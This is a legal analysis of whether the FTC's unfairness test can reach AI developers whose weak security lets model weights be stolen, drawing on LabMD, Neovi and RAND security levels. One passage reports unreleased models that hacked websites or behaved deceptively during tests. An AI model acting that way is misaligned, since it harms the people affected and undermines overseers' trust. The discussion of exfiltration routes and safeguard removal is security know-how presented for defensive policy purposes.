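# Can the FTC's unfairness test reach public harms from stolen AI model weights?

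## The unfairness test and the harms a stolen model can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, or the Commission) is the US agency that enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress created it in 1914 to police competition and in 1938 gave it direct responsibility for protecting consumers. Its authority covers most businesses, including ordinary software companies and AI developers, but not banks, airlines, common carriers and a few other kinds of business. When the Commission has reason to believe that a company is engaging in an unfair practice and that acting would serve the public interest, it issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if the evidence supports the charge, orders the company to stop. The company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals.

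It is unsettled whether the FTC's power over unfair practices covers a developer whose poor security lets someone steal a powerful AI model. The thief does the damage, and the people harmed may never have bought anything from the developer. Some of the damage may be to national security rather than to any particular person. Congress wrote a fairly exact test for unfairness, and the answer depends on how well its wording fits a kind of harm the drafters did not have in mind.

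### Unfair and deceptive

A practice is deceptive when it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. Unfairness covers harmful conduct whether or not the company misled anyone. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the Commission's Bureau of Consumer Protection, treats deception as a subset of unfairness. He reasons that false claims almost never benefit consumers, so in a deception case the Commission can skip the weighing of harms against benefits that an unfairness case requires.

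A 1984 Commission decision shows that a practice can be unfair without being deceptive. International Harvester had not told tractor buyers about "fuel geysering", which carried a risk of explosion. The Commission held that the accident rate, below 0.001%, was too low to break the implied promise that the tractors were fit for use, so the company's silence was not deceptive. But it found the silence unfair because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost very little, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

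A developer that advertises strong protection for its model but does not provide it may well have deceived its customers. But criminals might use the stolen model to rob a pensioner who never read the advertisement, and a developer that made no promises about security has not deceived anyone. An unfairness charge might cover both situations.

### The words of the statute

The unfairness test is in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). It begins by restricting the FTC, which "shall have no authority" to declare a practice unlawful as unfair "unless the act or practice causes or is likely to cause" a certain kind of injury. The restriction applies both to individual cases and to industry-wide rules. Most of the language comes from a letter the FTC (1980) sent to two senators, known as the 1980 Policy Statement, so that letter is the natural place to look for what the test's phrases mean.

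The "act or practice" is the conduct of the company that the Commission accuses. In a case about a stolen model, this would be the developer's weak security, not the thief's later fraud or sabotage. "Causes or is likely to cause" lets the Commission act on past harm or likely future harm, so it need not wait for a theft. Congress set no numerical threshold for "likely".

The harm must be a "substantial injury to consumers". In its letter, the FTC ruled out trivial and speculative harms. Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can qualify. Emotional distress ordinarily does not. In a footnote, the FTC added that a small harm to a large number of people may be enough, as may a significant risk of concrete harm. Subsection (n) does not define "consumers", which leaves room to argue about whether the term covers people who are not customers of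 the developer, or of any company.

The injury must also be one "which is not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". The rationale is that consumers normally protect themselves by choosing something else, and the Commission should not second-guess their choices. According to the letter, people could in some sense avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product before they buy it, but they are not expected to take precautions that cost too much to be practicable.

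Finally, the injury must be "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Most business practices do some good along with the harm, and the Commission has to look at the net effect. Weak security saves money, and some of the saving may reach customers as lower prices. The Commission also committed in 1980 to count the burdens any remedy would place on the company and on society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

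### How public policy lost its place

The Commission once worked under a looser test. For 25 years after 1938, it hardly distinguished "unfair" from "deceptive". In 1964, explaining a rule on cigarette advertising, it listed three factors: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injures consumers "or competitors or other businessmen". The Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), though it ruled against the Commission. The Court did not say how to weigh the factors against each other, and the Commission considered any one of them sufficient.

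Beales describes the decade that followed as one of overreach. The Commission tried to ban all advertising directed at children, arguing that it was immoral and went against general policies of protecting the young. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that unfairness might also be used against polluters, tax cheats and the employment of illegal immigrants. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse for several days, stopped it from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and did not reauthorise it for fourteen years.

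Pollution and tax evasion, both on Pertschuk's list, injure the public at large and only incidentally the offender's customers. In a stolen-model case, a complaint that a developer's weak security has damaged the nation would look similar, and a judge who knows the history would probably be wary of it.

The Commission tried to repair the damage with its 1980 Policy Statement, which all five commissioners signed. They made consumer injury the main criterion, subject to the three conditions that are now law, and dropped immorality as a separate ground, noting that the Commission had never relied on it alone. Public policy would usually serve as extra evidence of how much injury a practice causes, but it could occasionally support a case by itself where a legislature or court had already settled the matter clearly enough. Either way, the Commission would rely heavily only on policy that is widely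 shared and fixed in formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution.

Congress ended the second use when it added subsection (n) on 26 August 1994. The Commission may still weigh "established public policies as evidence to be considered with all other evidence", but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness. Beales takes this to mean that policy can no longer be an independent ground. The word "primary" leaves policy a supporting role, though the size of that role is open to dispute. The present text also omits the "competitors or other businessmen" of 1964, so only injury to consumers can make a practice unfair.

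### What a thief takes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers stored in files. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and the finished numbers are the model weights. RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models intend this. As ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains, they publish the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines.

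Most leading US developers keep their best weights secret. Customers send requests over the internet to a model on computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy, which the thief can retrain to remove the safeguards. Because the developer still has the original, it may not notice the theft. Even if it does, nobody can recall or switch off the stolen copy in the way that a bank can cancel stolen card numbers.

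The progress of other developers limits the damage. Once anyone can download an equally capable model for free, the stolen copy gives its holder no advantage. The head start is the months between the theft and that point. Criminals or foreign agents could have done any later harm without the theft.

Officials and journalists also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Many companies legitimately distil their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is about the unauthorised kind, in which foreign developers get round a provider's access controls. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing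 Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies as doing this systematically, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

None of this requires access to the weights, which matters to a legal case in several ways. A distiller ends up with a different model that has picked up some of the original's abilities. It is hard to establish how many, because CNAS concedes that the pattern of strengths in Chinese models fits distillation and the developers' own priorities equally well. This question doesn't arise when someone steals the weights, because they have the whole model. A distiller also has to keep querying the original, so the developer has a chance to cut off access, although the laboratories that Anthropic caught replaced their banned accounts within hours. Distillation involves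 loose control over accounts, while weight theft involves poor protection of the machines and staff that handle the weights. An official warning about "model theft" may therefore be no evidence about the security of weights.

### Whether it has happened

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's weights. The nearest thing to a precedent is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which appeared on the open internet while the company was sharing them with approved researchers.

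Outsiders have already gained unauthorised access to AI companies' systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai, 2026) describes a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and an unauthorised group's use of a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026. Reaching a model or a company's messages falls well short of copying the weights, but these incidents make the risk of weight theft harder to dismiss as fanciful.

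The most recent evidence is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic lack adequate protection against state-backed hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) was among the articles that relayed it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. Yet Anthropic's risk report in August had described state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that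 no frontier developer met that standard.

A thief who wants to keep an advantage has good reason to stay quiet, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Until a theft comes to light, an unfairness case has to rest on the words "likely to cause" in the test.

### Aggregated and collective harm

Aggregated harm is the sum of losses to individual people, even if there are millions of them and nobody can list them all. The Commission has long dealt with this kind of harm. In 1986 it found that the pest-control company Orkin had acted unfairly by raising the fixed annual fee on 207,000 lifetime contracts. The increase cost each customer about seven dollars a year and brought Orkin more than $7.5 million in extra revenue.

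Collective harm is harm to the nation, or to security in general, that does not divide into losses to particular people. If a rival military uses a stolen model to analyse intelligence faster, all Americans may be somewhat less safe, but an investigator could not identify any one person's loss of money or health. One way to distinguish collective from individual harm is to ask whether compensating every individual victim in full would remedy it. Compensation would remedy nearly all the harm from a wave of fraud, but the harm from losing a military advantage would remain because there would be no individual victims to compensate.

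An event can involve both collective and aggregated harm, and one can lead to the other. CNAS describes a Chinese military unit, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, that has worked with a private firm on a system built on a DeepSeek model. Any harm to Americans from that work is collective. The same paper warns that more capable Chinese models will make intrusions into US infrastructure faster and harder to detect, putting millions of Americans at direct risk. This is a forecast of aggregated harm. A lawyer arguing a case about collective harm will be tempted to describe it as a risk of later individual losses, but that argument is only as strong as the evidence that the losses will occur.

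### Three test cases

The three cases below are hypothetical, and their numbers are not estimates. In each case, a frontier developer protects its weights poorly, and the chance that someone steals them in any year is 5%. A security upgrade costing $400 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

| Case | Who uses the stolen model | What they do with it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud case | Criminals | Defraud the public | Consumers lose an extra $1.5 billion a month during the head start |
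| Outage case | A foreign state | Disables hospitals | 50 hospitals go down and 30 patients die |
| Silent case | A foreign state | Keeps it for military and intelligence work | Nobody observes any injury |

In the fraud case, the harm is the sum of many people's monetary losses, the kind of injury the Commission knows best. "Extra" losses are those beyond what fraudsters would have taken anyway. The case does not specify how long the head start lasts, so the total loss depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. Most of the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

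The outage case has fewer victims but much more serious injuries. Each death is a loss to a particular person, so this harm too is aggregated, although an attack on 50 hospitals would also do collective harm by showing what a hostile government can do. As in the fraud case, the developer's security affects the victims through the acts of a third party, here a state rather than criminals.

The silent case is meant to isolate collective harm. The foreign state may gain a lot from the model, and the United States may be worse off as a result. But an investigator would find no victims to interview or losses to add up, and could not tell whether no one had been hurt or the injury was hidden.

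## Naming the security failure and drafting an order against it

The Commission cannot charge the developer with the theft, the most obvious wrong in all three test cases, because someone else committed it. An order has to tell a company to stop doing something, so it must address the developer's own conduct.

A charge based on the theft would also punish developers for bad luck. A developer that buys the $400 million upgrade still faces a 1% chance of theft each year, while one that doesn't will probably avoid theft in any given year. A careless developer behaves the same way whether or not its weights are stolen. The charged practice therefore has to be something an investigator could have found before the theft, such as how many employees could copy the weights and whether anyone would have noticed.

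The Commission has brought dozens of cases over weak data security, and companies have settled nearly all of them. LabMD fought its case, which shows how heavily the outcome can depend on the way the Commission describes the failure.

### LabMD's leaked file

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) described the security failure at LabMD, an Atlanta medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. He was writing for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had marked the "My Documents" folder for sharing. From July 2007 to May 2008 that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Two to five million people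 were on the network at any given time, and any of them could have downloaded the file.

A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008. It then tried to sell LabMD its clean-up services, falsely claiming that others were searching for and copying the file. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. The following year, Tiversa gave the file to the Commission through an entity it had set up for the purpose.

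The Commission's complaint, issued in August 2013, went far beyond LimeWire. It alleged seven failings that "taken together" amounted to a lack of reasonable security: LabMD had no comprehensive security programme, did not test its networks for weaknesses, let employees see data they did not need, trained them poorly, did not require safeguards such as two-factor login, ran outdated operating systems, and did too little to prevent or detect intrusions. An administrative law judge, who hears the agency's cases first, dismissed the complaint for lack of proof that injury was likely, but the Commission reversed the dismissal in July 2016. It ordered LabMD, by then defunct, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with an outside assessment every two years. The order was to last until at least 2036.

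### What the appeals court decided

The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in 2018. It held that an order must forbid specific conduct, and it found that this one contained no prohibitions.

Tjoflat imagined the Commission telling a court that LabMD had broken the order by leaving out some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonably designed programme does not need *x*, and the Commission's expert testifies that it does. The order does not help the judge choose between them, so the Commission cannot prove a breach by the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge orders *x* anyway, the Commission can return to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect managing the company. Penalties at the time could reach $41,484 a day, and Tjoflat's court thought a company facing them was entitled to know exactly what it must not do.

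The court also said that injury to consumers is not enough to make conduct unfair. The conduct must also violate a "clear and well-established" standard found in the Constitution, statutes or the common law, which is the body of rules judges have built up through past decisions. The Commission had cited no such source, but the court took it to be the law of negligence, which makes people liable for carelessly invading someone else's legally protected interest. The court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice.

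The court assumed that the Commission had met the established-law requirement and ruled against it because of the order's wording. The result therefore did not depend on the requirement, and a later court could treat the requirement as considered dictum. The requirement also fits awkwardly with subsection (n), which says the Commission "may" consider established policies as evidence. The court called that passage ambiguous and declined to read it as permission to sue over injury alone.

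A drafter would still be unwise to ignore it. A company can seek review of a Commission order in any circuit where it does business, so an AI developer with customers in Florida or Georgia can take its case to the Eleventh Circuit. The Commission could avoid that court by suing for an injunction in a federal district court in another circuit, but it would then give up its own administrative process.

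If negligence has to supply the standard, the test cases rank differently from what the Commission's history would suggest. The Commission usually deals with financial harm, but American courts seldom let strangers recover for carelessness that costs them only money, so the fraud case is hard to make. The outage case is stronger because 30 patients die, and negligence law puts protection from death and injury first. In both cases the developer would argue that it should not answer for someone else's deliberate crime, and the reply would be that security exists to prevent exactly this kind of misuse by a thief. In the silent case the developer has not invaded any identifiable person's interest, so negligence cannot supply the standard.

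### Three ways to describe the failure

The narrowest charge would allege particular failures, such as letting an engineer acting alone copy the weights or leaving critical software updates uninstalled for two months. An order can then forbid exactly those failures. Tjoflat remarked that if the Commission had limited its complaint to the installation of LimeWire, it might have obtained an enforceable order requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs.

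A narrow charge is weak because thieves look for whatever is left open. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND points out that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because each kind can be a separate path to the weights. A developer could fully comply with a narrow order and still be easy to steal from. And if the thief turns out to have used a route the complaint didn't mention, the Commission will have charged a failure that did not cause the theft.

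Charging the lack of a reasonable security programme avoids that problem and matches how courts assess conduct in negligence cases. The Commission brought this charge against LabMD. The Eleventh Circuit rejected only the resulting order and left open whether such a charge is valid. So the Commission could in principle allege a generally unreasonable programme and ask for a specific order. But the court also reasoned that the remedy must be as definite as the complaint has to be, and a vague complaint is a poor basis for a list of precise commands.

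A charge of holding a dangerous model without matching security comes closest to what is distinctive about AI. Security that is adequate for a model that summarises emails may be reckless for one that can break into hospital networks. But it is hard to prove how dangerous a given model is; RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk from models as "a nascent field". The developer could also reply that the Commission is really attacking the decision to build the model, which would bring all the model's benefits into the argument.

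The developer's own documents may help here. Several developers have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches stated levels of capability. If a developer has classified a model at such a level, an order can forbid it to store that model's weights without listed protections. That prohibition is specific, and the judge does not have to decide how dangerous the model is. But it gives other developers a reason to understate their models' capabilities, so an order should not rely on the company's classification alone.

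The FTC's best course in the test cases is to charge specific security failures and use the model's capabilities to explain why those failures mattered. Reasonableness is then the standard for judging the failures, and the order does not need to mention it.

### A model that never leaves the building

The FTC Act covers unfair practices "in or affecting commerce". Developers keep some of their strongest models for their own staff, and a developer might argue that a model it has never sold is not in commerce.

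The argument that the commerce requirement isn't met would have been stronger before 1975, when the statute covered only practices "in commerce". In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court held that this did not extend to a candy maker's sales within its home state, even if they hurt competitors across the border. Congress added "or affecting" to close that gap. The practice at issue is also the weak security, not the sale of the model. A developer that uses an internal model to write the software it sells, and runs it on chips and data centres bought or rented across state lines, is engaged in commerce at every step. If criminals then use the stolen copy to empty bank accounts around the country, the effect on commerce is plain.

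LabMD's failure was also on a back-office computer, though the patient data came from services the company sold. The Eleventh Circuit quoted the commerce requirement without discussing it, so the case gives the Commission only weak support. A developer with an internal model has a better defence in arguing that the model has no "consumers", since nobody has consumed it. That is a separate condition of the test, so the Commission would still have to meet it after winning the argument about commerce.

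### A sample charge

Suppose that investigators look into the developer in the test cases and find the facts in the table further below, which are as hypothetical as the rest. A charge might read:

> Since January 2026 the developer has allowed about 900 employees to read the weights of its frontier model directly. Any of them can copy the full weights without another person's approval, and the developer does not limit the data its research tools send out of its network. These practices have caused or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which they cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

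The sample wording is meant to be more precise than the complaint in LabMD, which lumped seven loosely related failings into one unfair practice. Charging every failing separately would be more precise still, but the Commission would then have to prove that each one, by itself, was likely to cause substantial injury, and a late software update rarely is. The sample therefore groups the failings that together let a single employee, or a thief with a single employee's login, take the weights. Other routes to the weights, such as unpatched servers, would each have their own paragraph.

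The description of the practice is the same in all three cases. Only the description of the injury changes, and in the silent case there is very little to describe.

### A sample order

RAND stressed that its five security levels are a tool for calibration and "do not represent a standard", so a complaint that a developer "fell short of level 3" would repeat the mistake in the FTC's order against LabMD. RAND's individual security measures are more useful because many include numbers, and the order below adapts several of them.

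| What investigators find | The developer shall not | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep copies of the weights on laptops | Store the weights anywhere except on access-controlled servers | 2 |
| Staff log in with a password and a text message | Give anyone access to the weights without a hardware security key | 2 |
| Critical security updates wait 60 days | Run a production system more than 7 days behind on a critical security update | 3 |
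| 900 employees can read the weights directly | Give more than 50 people direct access, or allow it outside an isolated network | 3 |
| One engineer can make a full copy | Make a full copy without recorded approval from two people, one of them a named executive | 3 |
| Research tools have no output limit | Let those tools send out more than 1% of the size of the weights in a year | 3 |

A judge can enforce most of this order by counting people, days and signatures, without having to decide which expert is right about what is reasonable. The order would still have to define terms such as "direct access" and "critical".

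The output limit works because the weights are so large. For a one-terabyte model, 1% is 10 gigabytes a year, and at that rate a thief inside the company would need a century to remove the whole file. But a drafter should check the figures before copying them. RAND also gives the example of allowing approved researchers a gigabyte of output a month on each of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of that model. RAND warns that a thief could store each weight less precisely, or take only part of the model, and still have something dangerous. It advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. On that assumption, the 1% limit each year lets out at least 10% of what a thief needs, and a cautious drafter would set it lower.

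RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Two of their sharpest disputes were over how many people should have access to the weights and whether limiting output is effective or affordable. Limits on access and output are therefore among the hardest requirements to defend as something every careful developer would do, even though they are among the easiest to enforce. The experts agreed more about hardware keys and server-only storage, but RAND did not design level 2 to stop insiders, so those measures alone would not stop a bribed engineer.

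The measures an order should require also depend on who the thief is. Level 3 measures suit the fraud case, but against the foreign states in the other two cases an order would have to include some level 4 measures. At that level, RAND calls for storage that is physically separate from other systems, cables that limit how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence. Level 5, meant for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, was "currently not possible" in 2024, and the Commission could hardly call it unfair to omit protection that no developer could have bought. It would have to show that the charged failure made the theft easier even for a state. The test cases stipulate that the upgrade reduces the risk whoever the thief is.

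Work since 2024 has concentrated on that top level. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and data centre operators, are developing a technical road map and a standard for level 5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach it. RAND has also extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the design know-how behind a model, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An accepted standard would make it much easier to prove that a developer had fallen behind its peers, but a road map for the future does not.

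The technical limits in an order this precise will become outdated. RAND noted that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, because a thief could then steal one without exceeding the limit. The Commission could make the technical limits expire after three or four years and reopen the order to replace them, rather than bind a developer to 2026 numbers for twenty years. Formally amending the order, with notice to the company, would avoid the Eleventh Circuit's objection to judges rewriting orders during contempt hearings.

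### What an order cannot do

An order governs future conduct, so the Commission has to show, as Tjoflat describes the process, that the company has engaged in the unfair practice and will probably continue. A developer whose weights have just been stolen has every reason to tighten its security before the case reaches a judge, and it will then argue that there is nothing left to forbid.

Compensation for the victims is mostly out of reach. For decades the Commission obtained refunds by suing in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a lower court had ordered payment of about $1.27 billion over deceptive payday loans, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorise such awards. Section 19 does allow refunds and damages, but if the company has not broken a Commission rule, the Commission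 must first win a final order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Careless security does not meet that standard unless the developer also lied about it. In the fraud case, the victims could recover nothing through the Commission.

Fines come mainly from breaking an existing order. The maximum, which rises with inflation, was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that ignored one line of the sample order for a year would owe at most about $19 million. Ignoring all six lines would cost about $116 million, less than a third of the $400 million upgrade. A company that considered only the fines might choose to pay them. But the court could also order it to comply and punish it for contempt, and the Commission might find more violations to count. Facebook paid $5 billion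 in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

The Commission can also seek fines from companies that knowingly break one of its rules, and it could write a rule on the security of weights, though the procedure is slow. If it won a contested order against one developer, it could seek fines from any other company that knew of the ruling and continued the same practice, although that company could dispute both the facts and the law afresh. A settlement does not give the Commission this power, which is a reason to litigate its first case about weights to the end.

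No remedy can recover the stolen weights. In some settlements, such as its 2021 agreement with the photo app Everalbum, the Commission has made companies delete models they had trained on improperly obtained data, but deleting the developer's copy of a stolen model would leave the thief with the only one. The Commission also cannot require letters to everyone affected, as its order against LabMD did for the people in the leaked file, because nobody has a list of the people a stolen model may hurt. An order could at least require the developer to report a theft to the government within hours, which might give banks and hospitals some warning.

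### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026); METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an ABC News report that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, and notes that neither ABC nor CBS described the specific conduct under investigation.

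On 14 October the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can use to gather evidence before it sues anyone. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed them. The details come from one unnamed person who told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

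Documents on safeguards could well show how the companies protect their weights. But most of the incidents behind the inquiry involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests, and a complaint about that behavior would not necessarily mention the theft of a model. The request for marketing materials also suggests that the Commission is keeping open the option of a deception case, which would not require the unfairness test. Its interest in unreleased models does at least imply that it does not consider its authority limited to released products.

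In the latest known step, on 26 October, the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, and that Anthropic has warned investors of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

The Commission can open an inquiry without adopting a legal theory. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The Commission commits itself to a theory only when it votes to issue a complaint, and by early December 2026 it had announced no complaint against either company.

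## Whether people who never dealt with the developer are injured consumers

The sample charge alleges injury "to consumers". In the fraud case, most of them would never have dealt with the developer, and its lawyers would probably argue that the Commission can protect only a company's own customers. But Congress wrote "consumers", not "customers", and a person can be a consumer of banking or hospital care without having bought anything from an AI company.

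Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* traces the word "consumer" to a dispute over competitors. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not act against a practice that hurt consumers unless it also showed harm to a competing business. Congress responded in 1938 by banning unfair practices as well as unfair competition. Senator Burton Wheeler wanted the consumer to be "of equal concern before the law with the merchant". His contrast between consumers and merchants does not require the consumer to be a particular business's customer. But Wheeler was talking about people as buyers and users of things, which becomes a problem for the Commission when the harm falls on the nation.

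### Cases with strangers as victims

The most useful court decision is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It concerned Qchex, a website that from 2000 to 2006 let registered users create cheques and send them by post or email. A user needed only a name, an email address and bank account details, and for most of that time Qchex made no real effort to confirm that the bank account was the user's own. Fraudsters entered other people's account numbers. The court reported that Qchex had frozen more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those users had drawn nearly 155,000 cheques for a total of more than $402 million, over half the value of all the cheques Qchex produced.

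Many of the victims owned the bank accounts and had no dealings with Qchex. Others received the cheques. One woman's online suitor arranged for her to get a $4,000 cheque and talked her into wiring $3,000 of it to a supposed friend in Nigeria. The cheque was worthless, and she had to cover the $3,000 herself.

The trial court ordered Qchex to give up $535,358 in revenue, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment. Qchex argued that it had not caused the harm, that the Commission had not proved any, and that the victims could have avoided it. It does not seem to have disputed that the account holders were consumers. The court therefore assumed the point that matters most here, and a later court could consider it afresh.

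The Tenth Circuit had upheld a similar judgment the year before. From February 2003 to January 2006, Accusearch sold details of other people's telephone calls through its website, Abika.com. When a customer placed an order, Accusearch passed it to an outside researcher, who obtained the records. With a few exceptions, federal law forbids telephone companies to disclose such records without the subscriber's consent, so Hartz (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, concluded that getting them almost inevitably required fraud, theft or a breach of that law.

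Abika.com injured the people whose records it sold. Its customers got what they paid for, so there would have been no consumer injury if only customers counted as consumers. The FTC's *District Court Bars Sale Consumers Telephone Records Third Parties* (2008) reports the trial judge's findings that stalkers and abusers had put some people's safety at risk, others had paid to change telephone companies or improve the security of their accounts, and many had suffered real distress. The judge ordered Accusearch, which ran Abika.com, to hand over $199,692.71 in profits. On appeal, the company did not contest the finding that its conduct met all three conditions of the unfairness test, so the Tenth Circuit did not rule on who counts as a consumer.

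Accusearch argued that it had broken no other law. Judge Hartz, writing for the Tenth Circuit, replied that a practice can be unfair without violating any law besides the FTC Act. This is hard to reconcile with what the Eleventh Circuit later required in LabMD, so the Commission has a reason to prefer litigating in the Tenth Circuit over the Eleventh.

The Commission made its broadest claim about victims in an undefended case against Pricewert, which also traded as 3FN. Pricewert rented out internet servers, many of them in California, and advertised on forums for criminals. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2009) alleged that it hosted viruses, fraudulent websites and the control servers for botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. The agency had chat logs in which Pricewert's head of programming agreed to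 help a customer set up a botnet of 200,000 computers.

The complaint alleged injury to the owners of the hijacked computers and to "the public at large", because by some estimates botnets sent up to 85% of all spam. The injury to the public is still the sum of small harms to individuals, since each person with an email account loses a little time or runs a small risk of fraud.

Because Pricewert never answered, Whyte (2010) approved a permanent injunction by default in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC et al*, finding that the Commission's evidence supported it well. He wanted better proof before ordering Pricewert to pay the $2.16 million the Commission asked for. The FTC (2010) later announced a final figure of $1.08 million. The people hurt by the shutdown were Pricewert's own customers, some of whom ran lawful websites on its servers, and the court's receiver had to deal with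 59 claims from outsiders, most of them for the return of data.

The oldest of the four cases, against the tobacco company Philip Morris, is the closest to simple carelessness. Nader's *FTC Action Has Razor Workers on Edge* says that the company had owned the American Safety Razor Company since 1960. Philip Morris gave away sample razor blades in a way that could have let them reach small children, who had not bought anything or asked for a sample. It settled by consent agreement in 1973, so no court examined the FTC's theory. Settlements usually carry little weight as precedent, but the FTC cited this one in its 1980 letter to Congress as an example of a health and safety risk that can make a practice unfair. Congress took most of the present test from that letter, so a judge has some reason to think the test covers people like those children.

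| Case | Injured people | What the defendant knew or did | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris (1973) | Small children at risk from sample blades | Chose a careless way of giving out samples | Consent agreement |
| Accusearch (2009) | People whose telephone records it sold | Paid researchers, knowing that they used fraud | Litigated; Commission won |
| Pricewert (2009–10) | Owners of hijacked computers, recipients of spam | Helped criminals run botnets | Default |
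| Neovi (2010) | Owners of bank accounts, recipients of bad cheques | Expected fraud from the start and kept printing cheques | Litigated; Commission won |

### How much the defendant has to know

The third column of the table would be more useful to a developer with poor security than the second, because the developer has not helped the thief and stands to lose a great deal from the theft. In both contested cases that the Commission won, the company made money from each wrongful transaction and knew, or had every reason to know, what was happening.

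McKeown wrote that the FTC Act does not require actual knowledge of the harm. A company can be liable when its practices contribute to someone else's scheme and the injury is a predictable consequence. Subsection (n) supports her, since it does not mention knowledge or intent. But she was describing a company that had received thousands of complaints and whose president testified that he had expected fraudsters to use the site. She also stressed that Qchex itself caused harm by creating and delivering the cheques. Poor security is an omission, and a court that wanted to distinguish the case could easily do so.

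The developer might also quote Judge Hartz's remark in Accusearch that we would not ordinarily hold the builder of a highway responsible when a bank robber escapes along it. He was interpreting a statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post, so the remark does not limit the FTC Act. An armoury that leaves its doors open is also a better comparison than a highway, because a highway is open to everyone by design and the developer meant to keep its weights locked up.

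Goldman (2010), in *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices*, objected that the reasoning in the Qchex case could reach many internet companies, since there would be no PayPal fraud without PayPal. His objection is fair if the test requires only that strangers were hurt and that the company's service played a part. The test's other conditions therefore have to limit its reach. For instance, PayPal's enormous benefits to its users count in its favour when the Commission weighs harm against benefit.

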